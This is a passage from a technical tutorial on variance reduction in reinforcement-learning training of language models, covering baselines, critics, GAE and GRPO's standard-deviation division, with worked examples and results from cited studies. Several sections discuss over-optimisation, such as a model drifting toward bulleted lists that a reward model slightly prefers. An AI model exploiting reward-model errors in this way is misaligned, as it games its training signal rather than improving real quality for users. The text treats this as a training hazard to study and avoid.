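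ReMax's baseline, the score of the greedy response, is rather noisy when a judge does the scoring. In the running example, the noise in a single score has a variance of 0.64. The baseline is also off by the difference between the greedy response's expected score and the prompt's average. If the two are equal, the average squared advantage is 1.64, and if the greedy response is better by 0.6, it is 2.0. Sampling more responses doesn't reduce this error. With two sampled responses and a greedy one, the run generates and scores three responses but learns from only two. Replacing the greedy response with a third sampled one would take the same compute, lower the average squared advantage under the leave-one-out baseline to 1.5, and add another term to the update. Ahmadian and colleagues chose the leave-one-out mean over ReMax because it makes full use of every sample. ReMax looks better with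 a reward model that always gives the same response the same score, because the scoring noise disappears.

A baseline can also use rewards from other prompts. REINFORCE++ subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, which varies very little but is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't remove the variance between prompts. The average squared advantage is therefore about 5, as in the earlier table. The batch mean is a better baseline than the leave-one-out mean only if the variance between prompts is smaller than $\sigma^2/(G-1)$.

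Ahmadian and colleagues compared the leave-one-out mean with a moving average of all rewards since training began. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations, using a learned reward model, and had GPT-4 judge the results against reference texts. Averaged over three combinations of model and task, the win rate was 54.6% with the moving average, 61.3% with leave-one-out baselines from two responses and 61.9% with four. Some of the improvement over the moving average may come from the additional responses rather than the better baseline. Going from two responses to four lowered the win rate on one of the three combinations, from 47.6% to 43.7%.

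The same study added artificial noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. RLOO degraded less than RAFT, a method that samples several responses and imitates only the one with the highest score. This is because picking the highest score favours responses whose noise happened to raise their scores, while a policy gradient uses every response, so the noise cancels.

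This robustness does not extend to systematic reward error, because a baseline does not change how much that error contributes to the expected gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues note that they did not study over-optimisation.

### Mixing the two means

The leave-one-out mean is right on average but noisy, and the batch mean is steady but wrong for most prompts. Zeng and colleagues combine them, borrowing from a classical result in statistics that Stein and James published in the 1950s and 1960s. To estimate many averages at once, it often pays to pull each one part of the way towards their common mean. The shrinkage baseline is

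$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{-i}+\lambda\,\hat\mu_{\text{other}}$$

where $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out mean for the prompt, $\hat\mu_{\text{other}}$ the mean reward on the other prompts in the batch, and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1. Neither mean uses the response being rewarded, and if $\lambda$ doesn't either, the gradient remains unbiased.

To find the best weight, write $v=\sigma^2/(G-1)$ for the error variance of the leave-one-out mean and $s$ for the variance of expected rewards between prompts. In a large batch $s$ is nearly all of the other mean's squared error. The two errors are uncorrelated, because one comes from which responses the model happened to write and the other from how this prompt differs from the rest. The expected squared error of the mix is then

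$$(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2s$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=v/(s+v)$, at which point the error is $v(1-\lambda)$. The weight is thus also the fraction of the baseline's error that shrinkage removes. (The exact result for a batch of $n$ prompts multiplies the weight by $(n-1)/n$, which hardly matters at 64.)

With eight responses in the running example, $v$ is 0.143 and $s$ is 4, so the weight is 0.03 and the average squared advantage stays at 1.14 to two decimals. With two responses, $v$ is 1 and the weight is 0.2, so the average squared advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

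| Baseline | Average squared advantage, G = 2 | G = 8 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's exact expected reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | Unknown in practice |
| Leave-one-out mean | 2.00 | 1.14 | None |
| Group mean, corrected for step size | 2.00 | 1.14 | None |
| Greedy response | 1.64 or more | 1.64 or more | One response and one score per prompt |
| Batch mean | About 5 | About 5 | None |
| Shrinkage mix | 1.80 | 1.14 | None |

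Shrinkage helps most when groups are small and prompts have similar expected scores. If the standard deviation of the prompts' expected scores were 0.5 instead of 2, the best weight for a group of two would be 0.8, and the figure would fall from 2.0 to 1.2. For a group of eight, it would fall only from 1.14 to 1.09.

In practice the program has to estimate the weight from the batch. Zeng and colleagues estimate $s$ by the variance of the observed prompt means. Noise makes these means vary more than the expected rewards do, so the rule shrinks too little. For groups of two in the running example, it would give a weight of about 0.1 instead of 0.2, and an average squared advantage of 1.85. If all prompts had the same expected reward, it would give a weight of about one half when the right weight is nearly 1. Subtracting the noise variance, as in the measurement of a judge's stable spread, would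 correct this, but it is less certain to help in a real run. Zeng and colleagues tried a range of weights on two sets of logic puzzles where their coefficient was 0.43 and 0.41, and gradient variance was lowest at about 0.4, so the simple formula may leave something out.

### Shrinkage in training runs

Zeng and colleagues tracked gradient variance in four training experiments and found it 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower with shrinkage than with RLOO. The baseline alone cannot explain these figures. A perfect baseline would reduce the average squared advantage from $G/(G-1)$ to 1, a reduction of $1/G$, which is 25% for four responses and 50% for two. As long as the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, no prompt-level baseline can reduce gradient variance by more than this. The rest of the 67.1% reduction must have another source. Most likely, the two runs had produced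 different models by then, and the model trained with shrinkage gave more uniform answers.

A comparison on fixed samples avoids this problem. Zeng and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics questions from a 4-billion-parameter model to closely approximate the true gradient. They then drew small batches of 64 questions from this pool and measured how far each method's gradient was from the true one. Shrinkage reduced the squared distance by 12.5% with two responses per question, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. These figures are the ones to use for planning, at least for questions marked right or wrong.

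Even this gain shrinks when the gradients from different prompts point in different directions. On the two sets of logic puzzles, with four responses per prompt, a weight of 0.4 reduced gradient variance by 14.7% and 11.8%, close to the 10% that the formula predicts. On an equal mixture of the two sets, it reduced the variance by only 5.3%, although the rewards were distributed in much the same way. A better baseline does not change the variance between prompts' gradients, and mixing the puzzles increased that variance.

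The most careful test of accuracy, by Zeng and colleagues, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained the model for 500 steps with 64 questions per step, repeated each run with five random seeds, and averaged the final test accuracy. Before training, the model's accuracy was 40.0%.

| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
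| Shrinkage mix | 55.22% | 57.33% | 58.93% |
| Leave-one-out mean (RLOO) | 54.49% | 56.34% | 58.31% |
| Group mean (GRPO) | 53.68% | 56.24% | 58.28% |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | 54.70% | 56.47% | 57.76% |
| Batch mean (REINFORCE++) | 54.82% | 55.27% | 57.30% |
| Mean of the other prompts | 54.19% | 56.06% | 57.22% |

Shrinkage had the highest accuracy in every column, but its lead over RLOO was only 0.6 to 1.0 points. Accuracy typically differed by about half a point to a point between seeds of the same method, so each lead was between 1.4 and 2.3 standard errors. The three leads together are more convincing than any one of them. Doubling the number of responses had a larger effect, raising RLOO's accuracy by 1.9 points from two to four responses and by another 2.0 from four to eight. The other methods ranked roughly in the order expected from theory. The batch mean was slightly ahead of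 RLOO with two responses and a point behind with eight, and RLOO and the group mean were almost indistinguishable with four or more.

The differences were much larger on some tasks. In puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, shrinkage beat RLOO by 2.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the number of characters and the training set. Zeng and colleagues give a single accuracy for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed. A small improvement early in training can also grow when a model rarely solves a puzzle at first, because each success gives it more to learn from.

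The experiment closest to the running example used a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters instead of right-or-wrong marks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained for one pass over 179,000 prompts. Its win rates were higher with shrinkage than with RLOO: 56.7% against 55.3% on one version of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests; 7.4% against 5.6% on a newer version; and 23.4% against 20.2% on creative writing. These gains are encouraging because the tests were not scored by the reward model, so a run that had only exploited that model's errors would not be expected to show them. But this is one comparison at the end of training, so it can't show whether shrinkage brings over-optimisation sooner.

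### Medians for small groups

A single unusual score can shift the mean of a small group substantially, so *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) subtracts the group's median score instead. It samples one extra response to make the group size odd. The median response then has an advantage of zero, and the method leaves it out of the update.

Kim studies advantages that have the wrong sign because of an inaccurate baseline, rather than the scoring noise discussed earlier. To measure how often this happens, Kim drew 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and compared the sign of each advantage in the full set with its sign in random groups of two, four and eight. Wrong signs were most common in groups of two and four, and less common when the baseline was the median rather than the mean. In another experiment, deliberately reversing 5% of the signs reduced accuracy by about 4%. This test is harsher than ordinary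 noise because random reversals affect large advantages as often as small ones.

In five combinations of model and mathematics data, using the median as the baseline raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points for groups of two responses and by 0.0 to 2.6 points for groups of eight. Training took 6% to 26% longer. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, accuracy with two responses rose from 78.9% to 83.5%, nearly the 84.5% that the ordinary method reached with eight.

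The extra response might explain this, so Kim also trained with the mean of three responses and discarded the one with the smallest advantage. This control reached only 79.7%, but it does not settle the matter because the paper is inconsistent about the method being tested. One table lists the 83.5% run as sampling three responses, and another lists it as sampling four. At four and eight responses, where the tables are consistent, the control did slightly worse than the ordinary method.

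Whether the median suits a judge is another question. It resists outliers, but for scores that follow a bell curve it is a poorer estimate than the mean. In the running example the mean of three scores has an error variance of 0.33 and the median 0.45. The median also depends on the response being rewarded in a way that no change of step size can undo. With right-or-wrong marks, the median of an odd group is the mark of the majority, so only responses in the minority affect the update. For groups of three, working through the cases shows that the expected gradient for a prompt keeps its direction but shrinks by a factor of $p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. A prompt that the model solves half the time therefore counts for half as much as one that it almost always or almost never solves. (Kim also divides the advantages by a median-based measure of spread, which is zero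 for such marks, so that a small constant in the denominator sets their size.)

A mean baseline also cannot give a correct answer a negative advantage when rewards are binary, because a correct answer never scores below the group's average. Kim's reward for GSM8K, however, gives 1.5 out of 2 to a correct number written in a different form, and such an answer falls below the mean if the rest of the group scores 2. Kim limits the claims to structured rewards like this one and leaves open whether the benefit carries over to learned reward models.

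### How many responses per prompt

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the number of samples per task as both a statistical choice and a major factor in how much computation training requires. Zeng and colleagues find that runs typically use two, four or eight samples per task, and that even industrial runs rarely use more than 32. Larger groups improve the baseline, but if the total number of samples is fixed, they also increase the between-prompt term in Choi and colleagues' covariance formula.

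Putting the two effects together gives a rule of thumb. Let $W$ be the gradient variance from a single response to a given prompt with a perfect baseline, and let $\beta$ be the variance of the true gradient from prompt to prompt. With $B$ responses in groups of $G$ and leave-one-out baselines, the variance of the update is roughly

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{G}{G-1}\,W+G\,\beta\right)$$

which is smallest at $G=1+\sqrt{W/\beta}$. If the variance between prompts is a ninth of $W$, the best group size is four, and if it is a forty-ninth, the best size is eight. Noisier scoring raises $W$ and so favours larger groups. In the running example, a noiseless judge would cut $W$ to 36% of its value and move the best size from eight to about five. The formula is blunt near its minimum, so a group twice as large as the best one is usually a small mistake. It also ignores practical matters, such as the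 savings from processing each prompt once for several responses.

When a baseline doesn't require several responses to the same prompt, training can use one response per prompt and cover more prompts with the same total number of responses. *BASIS* (2026) compares this approach with multi-response methods on mathematical reasoning. It computes each prompt's baseline using information from the rest of the batch. Each step uses 512 prompts with one response each, while the multi-response methods use 64 prompts with eight responses each. *BASIS* performed about as well as the eight-response methods with half the training budget. It also often performed better than single-response training with no baseline or with the batch mean as the baseline. Its learning curves were steadier than those of the other single-response methods, some of which collapsed.

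When training repeats prompts, the baseline can also be a running average of each prompt's earlier scores. The training set in *BASIS* held 17,398 prompts. With one response per prompt, 300 steps of 512 prompts pass over it 8.8 times, compared with 1.1 times for the same number of responses in groups of eight. By the fifth pass, a prompt has four earlier scores to average. These come from older versions of the model, so the average is too low if the model has since improved. In the running example, averaging four scores gives an error variance of 0.25, and an average that is half a point too low adds another 0.25. The squared advantage is then 1.5, the same as for leave-one-out baselines in groups of three, but with only one new response per prompt. The estimate gets worse if the model learns quickly, and a prompt that appears only once has no earlier scores to average.

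## Baselines predicted by a learned value model

A critic, or value model, predicts the expected reward from the text so far. Because it learns from the scores of similar prompts, it can supply a baseline even for a prompt that appears only once. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is the best-known method with a critic. Early training on human preferences relied on PPO, but most open-source projects dropped critics after DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason well without one, as Wei, Pu and colleagues recount in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). Long agentic tasks have since revived interest in critics.

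### How PPO trains and uses a critic

The critic is usually a copy of the language model or the reward model, with a final layer that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. It learns by regression on the rewards of sampled responses. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\tfrac12\left(V_\phi(s_t)-G_t\right)^2\right]$$

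where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $V_\phi(s_t)$ the critic's prediction, $T$ the number of tokens and $G_t$ the reward still to come. A judge scores only the finished response, so $G_t$ is the same final score at every token. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the targets. The critic therefore learns the expected score, and scoring noise averages out over the thousands of responses in its training. A group mean averages only a handful.

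In each step, the model writes responses, the judge scores them, and the critic makes a prediction at every token. The program turns these into one advantage per token, updates the model, and only then fits the critic to the new scores. Fitting the critic first would make the baseline depend on the response being rewarded. (PPO also stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far, commonly 20%, from its value when the response was sampled.)

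A group mean gives every token of a response the same baseline, whereas a critic can lower its prediction after a mistake so that later tokens aren't penalized for it. In the running example, a perfect critic used only as a baseline gives an average squared advantage of 1.0 at the first token. By the last token, the prediction accounts for the whole response, and the average falls to 0.64, which is all scoring noise.

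### Generalised advantage estimation

The simplest advantage for a token is the final score minus $V(s_t)$. It contains the randomness of everything the model wrote afterwards, plus the scoring noise. The program can instead stop $k$ tokens later and let the critic's prediction stand in for the rest of the response. Write $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ for the change in prediction over one token, plus any reward received there, with $V=0$ after the last token. Adding up $k$ of these changes cancels the predictions in between:

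$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\delta_{t+l}=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}r_{t+l}+V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

Generalised advantage estimation averages these estimates with weights proportional to $1,\lambda,\lambda^2$ and so on, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The change $\delta_{t+l}$ occurs in every estimate longer than $l$ tokens, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Hence

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

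(Language-model training usually sets the discount factor to 1, so these formulas omit it.)

Suppose a response has three sentences, each treated as one step. The critic predicts 6.0, 6.2 and 6.5 before the three sentences, and the judge scores the response 7. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the score, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With $\lambda=1$ the advantages are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, which is the score minus each prediction. With $\lambda=0.5$ they are 0.48, 0.55 and 0.5. If the judge had given 8, the first sentence's advantage would rise by 1 at $\lambda=1$ but by only 0.25 at $\lambda=0.5$. A lower $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of scoring noise on early tokens, which no ordinary baseline can do.

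Setting $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias. Suppose the prediction after the first sentence is 0.4 too high. With $\lambda=1$, the first sentence's advantage doesn't change. The second sentence's advantage is 0.4 too low regardless of what that sentence is, so the error averages out, as with any baseline. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first sentence's advantage is also 0.2 too high; in general, its error is $1-\lambda$ times the prediction error. This error does not average out, because a different first sentence would have led to a different prediction.

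*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) argues that any value function can be used in this formula without adding bias. The paper's derivation eliminates the prediction subtracted as a baseline but not the predictions that replace later rewards, so the claim holds only at $\lambda=1$.

Systematic reward error can also enter through the critic. The critic learns the expected measured reward, so a perfect critic would pass on the judge's errors at their original size, but real critics generalise and may not. If the judge overrates confidence, the critic's prediction will rise as soon as a response opens confidently, and with a low $\lambda$ the opening tokens gain credit almost regardless of the final score. Even if someone then corrected the judge's instructions, training would keep pushing the model towards confident openings until the critic had relearned. It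 is safer to keep $\lambda$ close to 1 when the judge is unreliable.

### The accuracy a critic needs

At the level of whole prompts, a critic beats the leave-one-out mean if its mean squared error is below that mean's error variance, $\sigma^2/(G-1)$. With $s$ for the variance of expected scores between prompts, the critic has to explain more than

$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(G-1)\,s}$$

of that variance. In the running example, $\sigma^2$ is 1.0 and $s$ is 4.

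| Responses per prompt | Largest mean squared error | Typical error in points | Between-prompt variance explained | Explained variance against single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 75% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.58 | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| 8 | 0.143 | 0.38 | 96.4% | 77.1% |

The critic has to predict a new prompt's average score to within about 0.4 of a point to beat groups of eight, but only to within one point to beat groups of two.

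The last column matters because training programs don't have access to expected scores and instead report explained variance, which is one minus the variance of (score − prediction) divided by the variance of the scores. In this example, 1.0 of the total variance of 5.0 lies within prompts. A critic that predicted every prompt's expected score exactly would therefore reach 80% at the first token, so 77% there is close to the maximum.

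This calculation compares only prompt-level baselines, leaving out predictions inside a response, and assumes that both methods sample groups of the same size. A critic doesn't need groups, so it can spread the same number of responses over more prompts. If the gradient's variance between prompts is 1/49 of its variance within them, the case in which the best group size was eight, a critic with one response per prompt matches the group baseline at a mean squared error of 0.286 instead of 0.143. It must still explain 93% of the variance between prompts to do so.

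### What critics had learned in 2024

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of a critic's predictions. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model finish the problem 256 times from each step of a sampled solution and took the share of right answers as that step's true value. On the competition problems, the share of the 7-billion-parameter critic's predictions that fell within 0.05 of the true value started low and reached only about 65%. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. For most of the training, the critic picked the best of five sampled next steps hardly more often than chance.

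Yet the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally suggests a well-trained critic. The two findings are compatible. In the running example, a critic that predicted each prompt's expected score exactly but ignored the response would have an explained variance of 80% and would rank next steps at random. It would be an excellent prompt-level baseline but couldn't help assign credit within a response.

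Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh continuations. The model writes nine endings from each step, and the step's advantage is the change in their average reward. These endings are used only to estimate values, and the model isn't trained on them. VinePPO's iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds and one third of the time, respectively. Their PPO runs used $\lambda=1$, the best setting in their search, which avoids bootstrapping (the use of predictions in place of rewards), so a bad critic could only add variance. The comparison therefore doesn't show that bootstrapping hurt PPO. VinePPO's gain more likely came from reducing the noise that later steps add to a step's advantage.

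The method needs about 90 extra scores for a ten-step response, so it suits cheap verifiers better than paid judges. In the running example, the difference between two averages of nine scores has a variance of about 0.22, and real differences between steps add perhaps 0.04, so the average squared advantage would fall from 1.14 to about 0.26. Training on 90 more responses, if the run had the compute, would reduce the variance of the update by much more than this factor of four.

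### Repairs for long reasoning

PPO failed more visibly when responses grew to thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, and its accuracy fell as soon as training began while its responses became much shorter. They traced this to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score, so the critic's predictions rose steadily along each response. This made every $\delta$ too high. An early token's advantage includes more of these errors than a later token's, so early tokens received the largest advantages, and the model learned to end its responses sooner.

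The remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on complete rewards while the policy stays fixed. It also uses different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic's regression targets use $\lambda=1$, because at 0.95 the final score's weight would fall to 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end, and the critic would mostly learn from its own predictions. The policy uses a value slightly below 1 to reduce variance. With responses limited to a context of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on recent exams from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO.

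Some bootstrapping helped considerably in these runs. Accuracy was 41.3% with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 and 41.9% with 0.99, but 29.4% with 1, which means no bootstrapping. The contrast with Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose responses had at most 1,024 tokens, is consistent with the idea that the rest of a response adds more noise when the response is long. However, each setting has only one score, on a small test.

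No fixed value below 1 can suit both short and long responses. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore set $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens, so that the reach of the estimate grows with the response. Their ablation on AIME 2024, with the same size of model, removes one change at a time:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
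| VAPO without separate values of λ | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO with one response per prompt | 55 |
| VAPO in full | 60 |

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO overstates the critic's contribution, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that addition, which is unrelated to the critic, the lead is 4 points. Sampling sixteen responses to each of 512 prompts also did better than sampling one response to each of 8,192 prompts, although both total 8,192 responses. This weakens the case that critics make groups unnecessary.

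### Long agentic tasks

An agent may take dozens of turns and receive only a single score at the end. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the plain policy gradient, and this bound grows in proportion to the number of actions. This strengthens the case for a critic, which can distribute the final score over the steps. Its benefit depends on the batch size, since a larger batch reduces variance but can't remove the bias of an imperfect critic.

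They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, and the noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single trajectory's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

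If a critic gives an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 200, and a group mean gives 1 and 600, then with 100 trajectories the critic's gradient is closer to the true one, with a cosine of 0.52 against 0.38. With 10,000 trajectories the group mean's gradient is closer, at 0.97 against 0.89. The two are equally close at about 1,500. Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient in two simulated control tasks from about two million trajectories, and the formula matched the measured cosines with median errors of 0.003 and 0.015. In the harder task, where a simulated animal learns to run, the noise scale of the group-mean gradient rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

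Similarly, in the language-model runs, PPO's lead at smaller batch sizes shrank or disappeared at larger ones. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher with the best version of PPO than with GRPO at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO led or tied every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. Other runs trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that worked in a command-line terminal for up to 64 turns, with its reward decided by hidden tests. For this agent, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and all methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

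In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 trajectories per batch matched GRPO with 512 for about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. At the largest batch size, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The choice therefore depends on whether a run can use large batches. Generating the trajectories took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so a critic can save more computation than it adds if it makes smaller batches sufficient. However, a critic needs a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues give a figure of 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter critic with its optimiser, the same amount as for the policy.

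These results may overstate the benefit of learned critics. Wei and colleagues pretrained their critics and gave them material hidden from the agent. In mathematics this was the reference answer and a solution, and in terminal tasks it was the grading tests and the target state. A baseline can use such material as long as it gives no information about the next token beyond what the text so far provides. Open-ended chat has no such answer key, although a training run could give the critic the judge's grading criteria. The terminal results also come from one training run per setting, and GRPO divided its advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

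How much to bootstrap is unsettled. The formula for $\lambda$ gives the final score a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO overtook PPO in mathematics when this weight was 0.0045%, but only matched it when the weight was 14% or 51%. VAPO used $\alpha=0.05$, which makes the weight about two billionths, and still beat DAPO. In the control tasks, training without bootstrapping did almost as well as the 51% setting. For a noisy judge with stable errors, that favours $\lambda=1$ or a large $\alpha$, since the bias from bootstrapping would bring little benefit.

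### Signs of a failing critic

Explained variance near zero means that the critic is no better than a constant, and a negative value means that it adds variance. Explained variance also depends on how much rewards vary. If the between-prompt variance in the running example fell from 4 to 1 while the critic's squared error stayed at 0.143, explained variance at the first token would drop from 77% to 43%. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results. Its method had a higher explained variance than PPO late in training, but each policy produced its own responses, so the difference doesn't prove that its critic was better.

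Explained variance can also miss a critic that lags behind the policy. If the policy's average reward rises by 0.5 on every prompt and the critic's predictions don't change, the variance of the errors stays the same, but the mean squared error rises by 0.25. That increase alone exceeds the allowance of 0.143 against groups of eight. The average difference between rewards and predictions reveals the lag with no extra work. *VAPO* sets the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's to help the critic keep up.

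When collapse occurs at initialisation, response lengths fall in the first few steps, and advantages shrink steadily from the start of a response to its end. Plotting the average advantage against token position before the first policy update can reveal the problem. Pretraining the critic fixes it, but the pretraining must continue beyond a quick adjustment to the right range of scores. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect overfitting in the 150-step run.

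None of these checks shows whether a critic can distinguish a good next step from a bad one. Measuring that requires repeating the test from *VinePPO* on a small scale, by having the model complete each of a few dozen unfinished responses many times and comparing the average scores with the critic's predictions. With a noisy judge, 16 completions give each average an error variance of about 0.06, which is low enough to find large errors in the critic's predictions but not to rank steps that differ by a tenth of a point.

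## Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

Critics and group means only change what the program subtracts from a reward. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, also changes the scale. After subtracting the group's mean reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation $d$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d},\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Scores of 5, 6 and 8 have a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Scores of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 get the same advantages, although the gaps between them are ten times smaller. Division makes the squared advantages in every group average 1, unless all the scores are equal, in which case the group contributes nothing. In a group of two with different scores, one advantage is always 1 and the other −1.

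Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number. This scales signal and noise equally, so it removes no noise within a prompt. In the running example, the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 0.75, and about 30% of the advantages still have the wrong sign.

Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. Without division, a group with widely spread scores moves the parameters more than a group with similar scores. Division gives the same total weight to every group whose scores aren't all equal. If it amplifies noise, it must do so by giving a noisy prompt more weight relative to the others.

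The weights are also noisy. With eight normally distributed scores, $d$ is typically off by about 27%, so two identical prompts can get quite different weights. The divisor $d$ also depends on the response being rewarded, because an unusual score increases it. This keeps every advantage at or below $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of eight, which is useful if a reward model occasionally gives an absurd score. It also introduces a small bias, because the divisor, unlike a proper baseline, depends on the reward it rescales.

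### Which prompts gain weight

An appendix to *RAGEN-2* argues that division makes updates disproportionately noisy for prompts whose responses get similar rewards. It proves that the variance of one prompt's estimated gradient, after division, is at least

$$\frac1G\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{Var}[r\mid x]}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|s\|^2\right]$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the scoring noise and $s$ the score vector. The bound does grow as the reward variance in the denominator shrinks. But it measures the distance from the estimate to the mean of the divided gradient, and division rescales that mean too. Without division, both the bound and the squared length of the mean gradient change by the same factor, $\mathrm{Var}[r\mid x]$, so their ratio stays the same. The reward variance also includes the scoring noise, so the fraction can never exceed 1. It is 0.64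 for a typical prompt in the running example and 1 for a prompt whose responses are all equally good.

The harm from division appears only when we compare prompts. Suppose one prompt is typical, with a variance of 1.0, and all responses to another are equally good, so that its variance of 0.64 is pure scoring noise. Division raises this flat prompt's share of the squared advantages from 0.64/1.64 = 39% to half. Relative to the typical prompt's signal, the variance of the combined update rises from 1.64 to 2.0, and the batch would have to be 22% larger to compensate. The harm is modest because the judge's own noise keeps the flat prompt's standard deviation from getting very small.

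A reward model that always gives the same response the same score sets no such limit. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good, but their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 because the reward model slightly prefers bulleted lists. Relative to a group whose scores reflect real differences in quality and have a standard deviation of 1.0, division raises this group's squared weight from 0.0025 to 1. The push towards lists becomes 20 times stronger relative to the push towards quality, and if the reward model prefers lists on every prompt, these pushes add up instead of cancelling. Training makes such groups more common, since a model that has learned a prompt tends to give equally good responses to it. Division can therefore speed up over-optimisation.

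Division can also reduce noise when prompts differ mainly in how noisily the judge scores them. For example, suppose two prompts both have the usual spread of 0.36, but one has a noise variance of 0.37 and the other 1.77, as DeepSeek's judge showed on poor and middling travel plans. If both prompts have the same expected gradient, dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation raises the squared signal-to-noise ratio by 23%, because the noisier prompt gets less weight. The ideal weights, proportional to one over the variance, would raise it by 32%.

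So dividing by the standard deviation helps if standard deviations differ because of noise, and hurts if they differ because the model can learn more from some prompts than others. Scoring the same responses repeatedly, as described earlier, can distinguish these cases. A single prompt gives too few scores for a reliable answer, but scores can be pooled across a category of prompts, such as easy or hard ones.

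### Training with learned and sampled rewards

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved chat training by removing the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user requests, with eight responses per prompt and scores from a learned reward model. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on length-corrected AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. The study used the plain reward and two versions that multiplied it by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group.

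| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | Without | Creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.74% | 52.57% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × different wording | 48.48% | 53.82% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.64% | 55.15% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Five of the six comparisons favour training without division. For the plain reward, the confidence intervals on creative writing overlap slightly, with an upper bound of 65.6% with division and a lower bound of 64.6% without it. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the test but not variation between training runs, and each method had only one run.

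Li and colleagues explain the gain by modeling each reward as true utility plus noise. When responses have nearly equal utility, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small random differences until they are as large as real ones. "Noise" is a loose term here, because a reward model's errors are mostly systematic, as in the bulleted-list example.

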